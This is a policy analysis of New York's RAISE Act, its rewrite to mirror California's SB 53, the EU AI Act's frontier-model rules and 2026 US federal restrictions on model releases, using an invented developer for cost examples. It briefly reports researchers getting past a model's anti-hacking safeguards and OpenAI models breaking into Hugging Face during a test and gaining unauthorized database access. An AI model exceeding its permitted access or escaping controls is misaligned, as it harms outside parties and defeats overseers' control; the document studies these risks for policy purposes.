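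Lawmakers dropped two of the four requirements, the annual audit and the whistleblower protections, before they voted, and Governor Hochul removed the ban after the bill reached her. The New York State Senate's first version and the version of June 3 required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the auditor's report. The version of June 9, which the legislature passed three days later, has neither an audit requirement nor a whistleblower section. Bores explained that his office believed New York's labor law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

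| | Introduced, March 2025 | June 3, 2025 | Passed in June and signed in December 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Special whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Test for harm by a human misuser | Developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Same | Substantial factor, probable consequence and preventable | None of these tests |
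| Maximum fine, first violation | 5% of training cost | $10 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 15% of training cost | $30 million | $30 million | $3 million |

The ban's wording stayed the same in all three 2025 versions of the bill, but other changes weakened it. The stricter test for misuse made a violation harder to prove. Fixed fines also replaced fines that would have grown with the size of a developer's models. For Lark 5 alone, the original fines could have reached $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for later ones, twice the fixed amounts.

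### The campaign against the bill

The Senate passed the bill 58 to 1, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, but the legislature did not deliver it to Hochul until December 9. That gave the bill's opponents almost six months to lobby her.

The AI Alliance (2025) had already tried to stop the vote. Writing to legislative leaders on June 10 on behalf of open-source developers, academics and nonprofits, it said the bill would undermine New York's role as a major hub for AI innovation. Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked Hochul to veto the bill, arguing that it would be ineffective and stifle innovation. The Chamber of Progress told her that the bill lacked "a concrete benefit to public welfare".

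Transformer examined spending by one opponent of the RAISE Act, the American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group had signed New York lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025, and since the beginning of June it had spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the act and other state bills. Google had shown the group's ads about the act more than 6 million times. Some of the group's Facebook ads called the act bad for startups and offered a form letter to send to the governor, although the act covered only companies that had spent over $100 million on training.

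Gounardes told Transformer that he had not seen such intense lobbying since technology companies fought his social media bill two years earlier. On the day of the signing, his office cited "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). That figure may be right for the whole industry, but Transformer documented hundreds of thousands of dollars in spending by this one group, and some of that went toward fighting other bills.

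The bill also had influential supporters, including labor groups, investors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Transformer cited a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed it. Bores had shown early drafts to the AI companies the bill would affect, and he said some had engaged with it seriously. He blamed much of the opposition on venture capital groups that had declined to suggest changes and then spent money to kill the bill.

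### Hochul's rewrite

A governor of New York can negotiate changes to a bill with legislative leaders and the sponsor, sign the original bill, and rely on them to pass a second bill that makes the changes. The second bill is called a chapter amendment.

Hochul reportedly threatened at first to veto the RAISE Act unless lawmakers replaced its whole text with that of California's SB 53, as MultiState recounts. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) also reports that she proposed using the California law's exact wording. Lawmakers accepted SB 53 as the base and won back some stronger measures, including faster incident reporting, but not the release ban.

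Governor Hochul's official explanation was that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, quote more of her message, in which she called the changes "clarifications" that included "standardized criteria" for published frameworks. Her complaint fits the ban, since a developer could not know in advance which risks a court would find unreasonable. But the new text mainly specifies the subjects a framework must cover. It removed the vague safety standard without adding a clearer one for how safe a model has to be.

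The amended act also dropped the "probable consequence" and "substantial factor" tests, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). It therefore covers a wider range of risks than the original, but a developer may release a model that poses one of these risks if the developer's own framework allows it.

It is less certain why Hochul preferred California's text. The lobbying may have persuaded her. SB 53 also offered her a text that another large state had already adopted and that the biggest developers would have to follow anyway. Federal politics may have mattered too. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that she signed the act a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. But MultiState's account suggests that the ban in particular disappeared because the two sides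 agreed to start from SB 53, which had no ban, so it could survive only if lawmakers negotiated it back in.

### Signed with the ban still in it

On December 19, 2025, Hochul signed the text that the legislature had passed in June, including the ban, although news reports that month often described the agreed changes as if they were already law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, a law firm alert from January 2026, warned that the agreed revisions were not yet part of the enacted text. The New York State Senate's copy of the chapter amendment confirms this. It repeals the article that the June bill had added and replaces it with a new one, which would have been unnecessary if Hochul had signed the new version in December.

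Read literally, the original act and its amendment seem to have put New York's release ban in force for eight days. The original act was due to take effect on the 90th day after it became law, which the law firm Alston & Bird gave as March 19, 2026. The Assembly passed the amendment on March 11, but Hochul did not receive it until March 20 and signed it on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The amendment then postponed the original act to January 1, 2027, when the repeal of the ban also takes effect. The attorney general had little reason to use the ban, because both houses had already voted to replace it.

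## Should the law forbid releasing a model that its developer finds too dangerous?

New York's lawmakers replaced their release ban before any attorney general had used it, so nobody knows from experience how such a ban would work. The arguments for and against it rest on predictions about how companies would respond to competition, fines and legal uncertainty.

### Competition between developers

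Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the ban, argued that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage, though he wrote in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that no company wants its models to cause harm. In his example, Company A spends six months testing a model for safety, while Company B spends three and releases first. Company A loses customers, so it cuts testing of its later models to three months, then two, then one. A legal minimum that binds both companies would let Company A be careful without losing business to Company B.

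The developers' own policies support this account. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their promises depend on what competitors do.

A release ban would relieve only part of the pressure, though. New York's ban set no minimum testing time, so Company B could still have tested for three months, released a model that was safe enough and won the customers. A ban also relieves pressure only from competitors that the law covers. The AI Alliance's *Don’t let the RAISE Act drive New York’s innovators, researchers, and businesses away*, a campaign page by a coalition that promotes open AI development, warned that the act would not cover foreign developers and would give them an advantage. That was true only of those that spent too little on training to count as large developers, because the act applied to any large developer's frontier models in use in New York. But the state might have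 struggled to collect a fine from a company with no American office.

Bores pointed to cybersecurity as proof that a legal minimum works. New York set security requirements for financial institutions in 2017, and its SHIELD Act of 2019 required any business holding New Yorkers' private information to protect it with reasonable measures. The attorney general has won cases against companies that didn't, and financial firms did not leave Wall Street for Delaware. This is good evidence that companies can live with a legal duty to be reasonable. It is weaker evidence that the duty prevents harm, because Bores cited lawsuits and settlements, not a fall in data breaches. Breaches are also common, so regulators and courts have had many cases to learn from, whereas they have had no catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

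### Publishing a danger and releasing the model anyway

SB 53 allows a release that is hard to defend. Once Larkfield, the invented developer, has deleted its promise to wait for a working filter, it can release Lark 5 the same day it publishes a report admitting that the model helps novices make a biological weapon and that the filter often fails. By contrast, federal law requires a carmaker that finds a safety defect to tell owners and fix it for free.

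Defenders of SB 53 can reply that no sensible company would publish such a report and release the model anyway, because its customers and staff would revolt. But a real report would probably describe the filter in milder terms, and customers who face little danger themselves may not mind. Defenders can also reply that other law still applies. If someone used Lark 5 in an attack, the victims could sue Larkfield for negligence and use its own report as their best evidence.

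Lawsuits work badly for this kind of harm. They begin after people have died, and the victims would have to show that the attacker had relied on Lark 5. Even if they could, Larkfield might be unable to pay. Suppose that waiting ten weeks would prevent a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 million, more than the $6.7 million in sales that Larkfield would lose by waiting, so society is better off if it waits. But if Larkfield's assets are worth $30 billion, no court can collect more than that. The company's own expected loss is at most $3 million, so it does better financially by releasing. Larger damages awards wouldn't change this, because the company would already be bankrupt.

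A release ban lets the attorney general go to court before anyone is hurt. But New York's attorney general would not have received the test results, so before a disaster the ban would probably have worked mainly by leading company lawyers to refuse to approve a risky release.

The question is also who should decide how much danger the public has to accept. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, calls for decisions about managing frontier risks to be made by representative government, "not by private companies acting alone". That doesn't commit OpenAI to supporting a release ban, but it is hard to reconcile with a law that lets the developer alone decide whether a known danger is acceptable.

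### Is "unreasonable" too vague?

The AI Alliance objected that "unreasonable risk" is subjective and creates extreme legal uncertainty. Larkfield's lawyers could not predict whether a court would accept a filter that fails in 14 of 100 attacks, or in 5, or in 1. A cautious company might therefore hold back a model that a court would have allowed, and the public would be unable to use it.

Supporters can answer that courts routinely judge whether doctors, drivers and manufacturers acted reasonably. But those judgments draw on long experience and settled professional customs, and frontier AI has little of either. The SHIELD Act also lists the elements of a reasonable security program, and New York could have made its release ban clearer by adding a similar list.

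Hindsight makes the problem worse. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. After an attack, a judge might see the 14 failures as an obvious warning, even if most experts had thought them tolerable in March. New York's attorney general could have sued before an attack, but a case is much more likely to attract attention afterward. A law could help by telling courts to consider only what a developer could have known on the day of release, although judges can't entirely forget what happened next.

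Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked why a model that had passed an independent audit should also have to meet a reasonableness standard. The audit checked whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol and the act, so a developer with a lax protocol could pass the protocol part and still release a dangerous model. Rinehart's objection would be much stronger against an audit that measured how dangerous the model was. Lawmakers had removed the audit two days before the article appeared.

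Rinehart also asked several AI models how many hours a developer would need to comply with the bill. They estimated between 1,070 and 2,810 hours in the first year and between 280 and 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart took the wide range as a sign that the costs were unpredictable. But even 2,810 hours at $300 an hour would cost about $840,000, less than 1 percent of the $100 million that a company had to spend on training before the bill applied to it. These estimates leave out what would be Larkfield's largest cost, the ten weeks without sales of Lark 5.

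### Is the developer the right company to regulate?

Rinehart's more basic objection was that the danger lies mainly in access to hazardous materials. Training a model to behave well does more to prevent accidents than to stop people determined to misuse it. Howell's *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026) similarly argued that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that developers cannot and should not be expected to do it alone.

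This is a good argument for additional rules, such as making companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers. A bank can also limit what an AI agent may do inside its systems. But no industry regulator supervises a terrorist who uses a model, and the model might help with several steps of an attack while a DNA seller can block only one. New York's bill required "appropriate safeguards", which could include the filters and monitoring outside the model that Rinehart preferred, so it did not require developers to solve the problem through training.

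The objection is harder to answer for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run and modify them. If Larkfield runs Lark 5 on its own computers, it can improve the filter and close the accounts of suspicious users. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither, and users can remove the filter. In a letter to New York's legislative leaders, the AI Alliance predicted that the bill would act as "a de facto ban on the release of large open source models". It also warned that developers might forbid New York companies to use their models, leaving startups to pay for an alternative or work with outdated technology.

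The New York State Senate's text of the bill required developers to describe how they would test whether other people could increase the risk by modifying a model, combining it with other software or using it to create another frontier model. The AI Alliance overstated some of the bill's other burdens. It wrote that the act would regulate developers who spent more than $5 million on a model distilled from a frontier model, but a startup that did this would have been a large developer only if it had also spent more than $100 million training frontier models.

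A developer's lack of control after release is also the best reason for the law to be strict before release. A court can order Larkfield to switch off a model on its own computers, but it can't retrieve copies of the weights from thousands of strangers. Developers could still publish models that are safe without a filter, for example because they were never trained on the dangerous biology. But small companies and researchers, including those who study open models to make AI safer, would lose access to some of the most capable ones.

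### What governments know, and the case for transparency first

A government that forbids unreasonable risks has to be able to recognize them. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) wrote that the United States has no reliable way to measure frontier risk, no agreed process for acting on it and no institution built for either task. John Bailey, who works with the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favors free markets, was criticizing the federal government's improvised reactions after Anthropic released two powerful models in June 2026. His criticism also supports writing a rule into law, because alarmed officials may act even when no statute defines which risks are too great.

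Some officials had wanted a system like the one for approving new drugs. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* objects that AI models are not drugs. A drug trial usually tests a substance against a particular disease, while people use a frontier model for thousands of tasks, including some that its developer never considered. This objection is stronger against approval, which requires the state to judge every model in advance, than against a ban like New York's. Under that ban, the developer would have judged the model first, and the state would have had to prove its case only if it sued.

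In a later report, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Bailey compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois and calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point", because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write a figure such as 1 in 100 into a statute, where it would go out of date. It is a weaker reason to reject a ban on unreasonable risk, since a court can apply the same words to new tests and better safeguards. However, such a general standard is less clear than a fixed figure, and it is hard to predict how a court will apply it.

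In their Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. They think SB 53 can ease the dilemma because it makes companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, disclose evidence that can guide later rules. They do not think lawmakers should stop there. They note that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, dangers that were hypothetical until recently.

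In response to the fear of locking in a bad rule, Bores told Tech Brew in *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* that New York passed 774 laws in 2023, while Congress passed 27, and that the state regularly changes or ends old ones. He said he would consider it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years. But the state may still not fix this law in time. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that the computing needed for a given level of ability has often halved every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only an eighth as many in four years, and would escape any law that kept today's threshold, whether a transparency law or a ban.

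Of the two possible mistakes in the evidence dilemma, failing to stop a dangerous model is the more serious. If a ban wrongly delays Lark 5, customers get it in May instead of March, but thousands of people could die if a dangerous model is released because there is no ban. This favors acting early against the worst dangers, at least while the delays are short. Long delays to many models would do much more harm, because people also use AI for things like medical research.

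Waiting for evidence also makes sense only if the evidence will become available. OpenAI's models hacked another company, but the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report. A release ban could make evidence even scarcer, though, because companies would have a reason to test less thoroughly and record less if they knew their results could block a release.

### How the rules change a company's choices

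A simple calculation shows how different rules could push Larkfield toward weaker promises or less testing. It counts only money, and all the figures are invented for illustration:

- Waiting ten weeks to fix a filter costs $6.7 million.
- There is an even chance that the next model will be dangerous without that wait.
- If Larkfield breaks the law, there is an even chance that the state discovers and proves it.

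Suppose first that the law punishes only broken promises. Under SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation, Larkfield's expected fine for breaking a promise to wait is $500,000. Keeping the promise would cost $6.7 million, so Larkfield releases the model early. If lawmakers raise the maximum fine to $20 million, the expected fine becomes $10 million, and Larkfield waits.

But Larkfield also decides what to promise. With the $1 million fine, a clear promise costs it $250,000 on average, because there is an even chance that the promise will matter, and if it does, the expected fine is $500,000. With the $20 million fine, the same promise costs $3.35 million on average, because half the time Larkfield will have to wait. A vague promise to use "appropriate" safeguards costs almost nothing in either case. The larger fine makes Larkfield more likely to keep a clear promise, but also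 makes that promise about 13 times as expensive to give.

A minimum standard set by the state removes the advantage of vague wording. If every filter has to stop 99 of 100 attacks, Larkfield's average cost is still up to $3.35 million, but its rival Corrigan faces the same requirement. Bores's argument about competition is strongest here. If $4 million of Larkfield's $6.7 million loss comes from customers who would switch to Corrigan, waiting costs Larkfield only $2.7 million when both companies have to wait.

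The state may choose the wrong figure for a minimum standard. If stopping 95 of 100 attacks would have been just as safe, both companies and their customers lose weeks with no gain in safety. If attackers invent a method that the official test doesn't include, even a perfect score gives no protection against it. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government set binding standards on a fixed cycle, so that old figures don't stay in force indefinitely. According to the Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a bill in Congress would also let a federal body, not the company, decide how much risk is acceptable.

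Now suppose the law forbids a release only when the developer's own tests find the danger. Thorough tests cost $1 million and find every danger, while superficial tests cost $200,000 and find one in five. The fine is $20 million, so the expected fine for a violation is again $10 million. The table shows Larkfield's average cost.

| Rule | Thorough tests | Superficial tests | No tests |
|---|---|---|---|
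| No release if the developer's own tests find the danger | $4.35 million | $0.87 million | $0 |
| The same rule, plus a duty to run some tests | $4.35 million | $0.87 million | $10 million |
| No release if the developer knew or should have known of the danger | $4.35 million | $4.87 million | $5 million |

Thorough testing costs Larkfield an average of $4.35 million under every rule, because the tests cost $1 million and the company has an even chance of losing $6.7 million by waiting. If the law punishes only known dangers, the cheapest choice is not to test at all. A duty to run some tests makes that choice expensive, but Larkfield can satisfy the duty with superficial tests that miss most dangers.

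Under a "knew or should have known" rule, a company is responsible for any danger that a reasonable developer would have found, even if its own poor testing missed it. This makes thorough testing the cheapest choice only if the expected fine is above $8.7 million. With New York's original maximum of $10 million for a first violation, the state would have to catch and defeat more than 87 percent of offenders, unless the threat of a court order to withdraw the model added to the pressure. SB 53's $1 million fine for a single violation would be too small even if every offender were caught.

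Each remedy has drawbacks. A duty to test thoroughly costs $1 million for every model, including harmless ones, and someone has to define "thoroughly". That is hard even for a willing company. Anthropic admitted that some of its early tests had left out basic techniques for revealing what a model could do. A "should have known" rule leaves the definition to a court, which brings back the problems of vagueness and hindsight. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes requiring tests before release, and adequate safeguards whenever those tests confirm a dangerous ability. This would close the gap left by a ban on known dangers, as long as the government could tell good tests from poor ones.

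Real companies also respond to their consciences, employees and reputations. Larkfield tested Lark 5 carefully and made a clear promise even though it faced no large fine. These financial pressures matter most for a developer that is already inclined to cut corners, or for a careful one that is losing to a rival that cuts them.

### Three ways to write the duty

Bores described his bill as imposing two different duties, and the ban in its text was a third. He told Tech Brew that the bill was light regulation, which only made each developer write a safety plan and "stick to it". In Transformer, he wrote that developers must not release models that "their own tests find" would unreasonably risk catastrophe. The bill itself banned any release that would create an unreasonable risk, whatever the tests had found.

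| Duty | Who decides what is too dangerous? | Does a rival's similar model matter? | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow your own framework | The developer | Only if the framework says so | As far as the framework does |
| Do not release if your own tests fail | Mostly the developer, through its tests | It depends on what the tests compare | No |
| Do not release if the risk is unreasonable | A court | Yes, it can help the developer | Only if the law defines "release" or "deploy" broadly |

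Whether the law covers Larkfield and Corrigan depends on its wording. If the law only enforces Larkfield's own framework, deleting the promise protects the company. Deleting it doesn't help if the law forbids releases after failed tests, because Larkfield already has the bad results on file. Larkfield could then argue only that these results don't count as a failure, so the law would need to define failure. Corrigan may be better off because it was less careful. If it promised nothing and ran no tests, it violates neither duty. Only a ban on unreasonable risk, or a "should have known" rule, would cover Corrigan too.

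#### Dangers that rivals' models already pose

Larkfield wants to argue that Lark 5 adds little danger once Corrigan has released a similar model. If the law enforces only Larkfield's framework, this argument fails, because the framework makes no exception for what competitors have released. A framework with such an exception, like OpenAI's, could allow the argument.

Under a rule based on the developer's own tests, a developer that can choose the comparison group can determine whether its model passes. Lark 5 fails if Larkfield compares novices who have the model with novices who have only a search engine. If the second group can also use Corrigan's model, the difference between the groups could almost disappear, and Lark 5 would then pass.

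A court applying the unreasonable-risk standard could also consider Corrigan's model. New York's original act expressly let a developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. Taking Corrigan's model into account is fair to Larkfield, but it could let the danger grow step by step. Suppose the yearly chance of a successful attack is 1 in 10,000 with neither model on the market, 3 in 10,000 with either one, and 3.2 in 10,000 with both. The first release triples the risk, and the second adds only a fifteenth to it. If each company expects the other to release anyway, both can defend releasing by saying it adds almost no risk.

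Lawmakers could prevent this by telling courts to ignore the risks from other frontier models. SB 53 already does something similar. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangers from information that people can find elsewhere. Gluck summarizes the exclusion as covering information from "another source", but under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that source can't be a foundation model, a broad category that includes frontier models. Larkfield therefore can't use the exclusion to dismiss a danger just because Corrigan's model gives the same answers. Under a release ban, the same approach would sometimes keep a model off the market even though it added very little risk. It would also give the attorney general a reason to act against Corrigan first.

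#### Models used only inside the company

A company can also create danger without releasing anything, for example if a model escapes its control while helping engineers write software. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover internal use, and the developer has to keep whatever promises the framework makes about it. Larkfield's promise about the filter concerns only releases, so its 300 engineers may keep using Lark 5. A rule against releasing a model that fails its tests wouldn't stop them either.

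New York's original ban went further and covered some internal use. The act exempted work on developing "the frontier model" itself, although the AI Alliance wrote that it had no exception for research and development. The act had no similar exemption for developing other models, so, read literally, the ban would have covered engineers who used Lark 5 to build Lark 6 if that use created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The failed filter would hardly matter in such a case, so the attorney general would need evidence of a different danger, such as signs that Lark 5 might escape its controls.

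The exemption for evaluation also left a gap. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability, and a similar test in New York would probably have been exempt as an evaluation. A court might find that the exemption ended when the models left the test environment, but the text does not address this.

Internal use becomes more important as AI does more of the work of building AI. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and might then improve very quickly. A company could reach that point with a model it never releases. On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom proposed a cap on recursive self-improvement, along with minimum safety standards for developers (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

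## Where can governments already stop a release?

New York repealed its release ban without ever using it, but the European Union and the United States can keep a frontier model off the market. The European Union requires developers to reduce serious risks, and most leading developers have also promised not to release a model that fails their own safety criteria. The United States has no statute defining when a model is too dangerous to release, but in June 2026 the federal government used powers that Congress wrote to control exports to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

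### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could seriously harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2, 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

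The Act gives few details on how to do this, so the European Commission, the EU's executive body, appointed independent experts to write a code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer decides whether to release a model in five steps:

1. It sets criteria for acceptable risk. For each systemic risk, it defines measurable levels, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains which levels are acceptable and why.
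2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be.
3. It compares the results with its criteria, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards work less well than expected.
4. It goes ahead only if every systemic risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, or add safeguards and assess the risks again.
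5. It explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer has to send this report before it puts the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary.

In the fourth step, signatories commit to deciding whether to proceed with a model's development and use as well as its release, according to the Code's text as reproduced on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

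Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. Signatories can rely on the Code's safety and security chapter to comply with the Act's duties on systemic risk (European Commission, 2025), while other developers must show compliance another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

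Like SB 53, the Code lets each developer choose its own limits, but a company has less room to set very loose ones in Europe because it must justify its criteria to a regulator that can read the full framework. The Code also requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, defined as one that "goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). If most leading developers have filters that stop 99 of 100 attacks, a company whose filters stop only 80 will find it hard to call its framework state of the art. But the Code contains no such figure, so the AI Office would have to argue this case by case.

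### What the Commission can do

Breaking a promise made under the Code is not automatically illegal, but the Commission, which enforces the Act, would treat it as evidence that the developer had failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. If an evaluation gives it a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to add safeguards. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or ignores such a demand can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

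The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties themselves. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. By early December 2026 the Commission had held its powers for four months, so it is too early to judge how strictly it will use them.

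### Larkfield in Europe

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has signed the Code and uses the same framework in Europe as in California. Lark 5's filter lets through far more attacks than the framework allows, so the model fails Larkfield's criteria. The company has promised to keep Lark 5 off the European market until the filter is ready in mid-May.

If Larkfield releases Lark 5 in Europe on March 15 and admits that the filter fell short, it gives the Commission strong evidence against itself. Claiming that the filter works is even riskier, because the Commission can fine a developer solely for giving false information in response to a formal request.

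The European rules differ most from SB 53 if Larkfield deletes the promise on March 14. The Code allows changes, but Larkfield would have to send the new framework to the AI Office and explain why a filter it had considered far too weak was now good enough. Its rival Corrigan's upcoming release of a similar model would not explain that. Larkfield could also abandon the Code, but the Act would still require it to reduce the risk. Corrigan has the same duty if it sells in Europe, even if it never promised a filter.

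No European official has to approve Lark 5 before its release, though, and the Commission would probably need more than two months to evaluate the model and order a withdrawal. Larkfield would therefore worry mainly about the fine. With $4 billion in annual revenue, it could owe up to $120 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. If an early release earns an extra $6.7 million, a 6 percent chance of the maximum European fine would make waiting cheaper.

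Larkfield could also get around the European rules by releasing Lark 5 in the United States in March and in Europe in May. It would lose only about two months of European sales. A terrorist could use the American version to start an epidemic that spreads to Europe, so the EU can't fully protect its residents by controlling its own market.

### The federal order on early access

The Trump administration came into office opposed to AI regulation and has asked Congress to override state AI laws. It began to reconsider federal oversight in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that had reportedly found thousands of software flaws. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, one of the president's economic advisers, said the government was studying an order that would allow powerful models to be released only "after they've been proven safe".

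The order that President Trump signed on June 2 was much milder. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs officials to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and cybersecurity, sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners.

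Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned that the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to find the dangers.

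The government shut off access to the most powerful model on the market ten days after President Trump signed the order. Many observers had taken the order's mild wording at face value. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* had concluded that the administration still had "little appetite to regulate the booming AI industry".

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

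On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm alert, called the requirement the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

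Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter cited a section that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce can impose such a requirement by sending one company a private letter. The public saw this letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. The Harvard Law Review pointed out that nobody had settled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

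Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the flaws in the demonstration were minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an anonymous senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Anthropic's account is much more detailed, but it comes from the company with the most to lose, and the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check it.

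Anthropic's argument that a model adds little danger if people can get the same help elsewhere is the one Larkfield would like to make about Corrigan. It is unclear whether the government accepted it. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. Commerce let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to CyberScoop, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No published rule had required that approval or a 99 percent block rate.

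### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The government restricted OpenAI's next model without issuing an order. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had planned to open it to everyone but had changed course "at the request of the US government". According to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, which cites Politico, the White House's science policy and cybersecurity offices were involved. OpenAI complied but, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8 the administration allowed a broad launch.

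The administration finished the voluntary framework around August 1 but did not publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text on September 1. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found.

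According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a list of those records shows that the framework is a seven-page document and that another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners may use a covered model before its release. The messages date from June 25 to September 17, so officials kept clearing partners long after the disputes over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had ended. The record the government cited on legal authority was a draft executive order from May.

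Some companies know more about the rules than the public does. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large developers had read the rules, while the government had largely left out open-source developers. A small developer may therefore have to plan a release without knowing whether the rules cover its model, while its largest competitors know.

### Is this a licensing system?

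In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, one that exists in practice but not in law. Adam Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a think tank aligned with the Democratic Party. His open questions included which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

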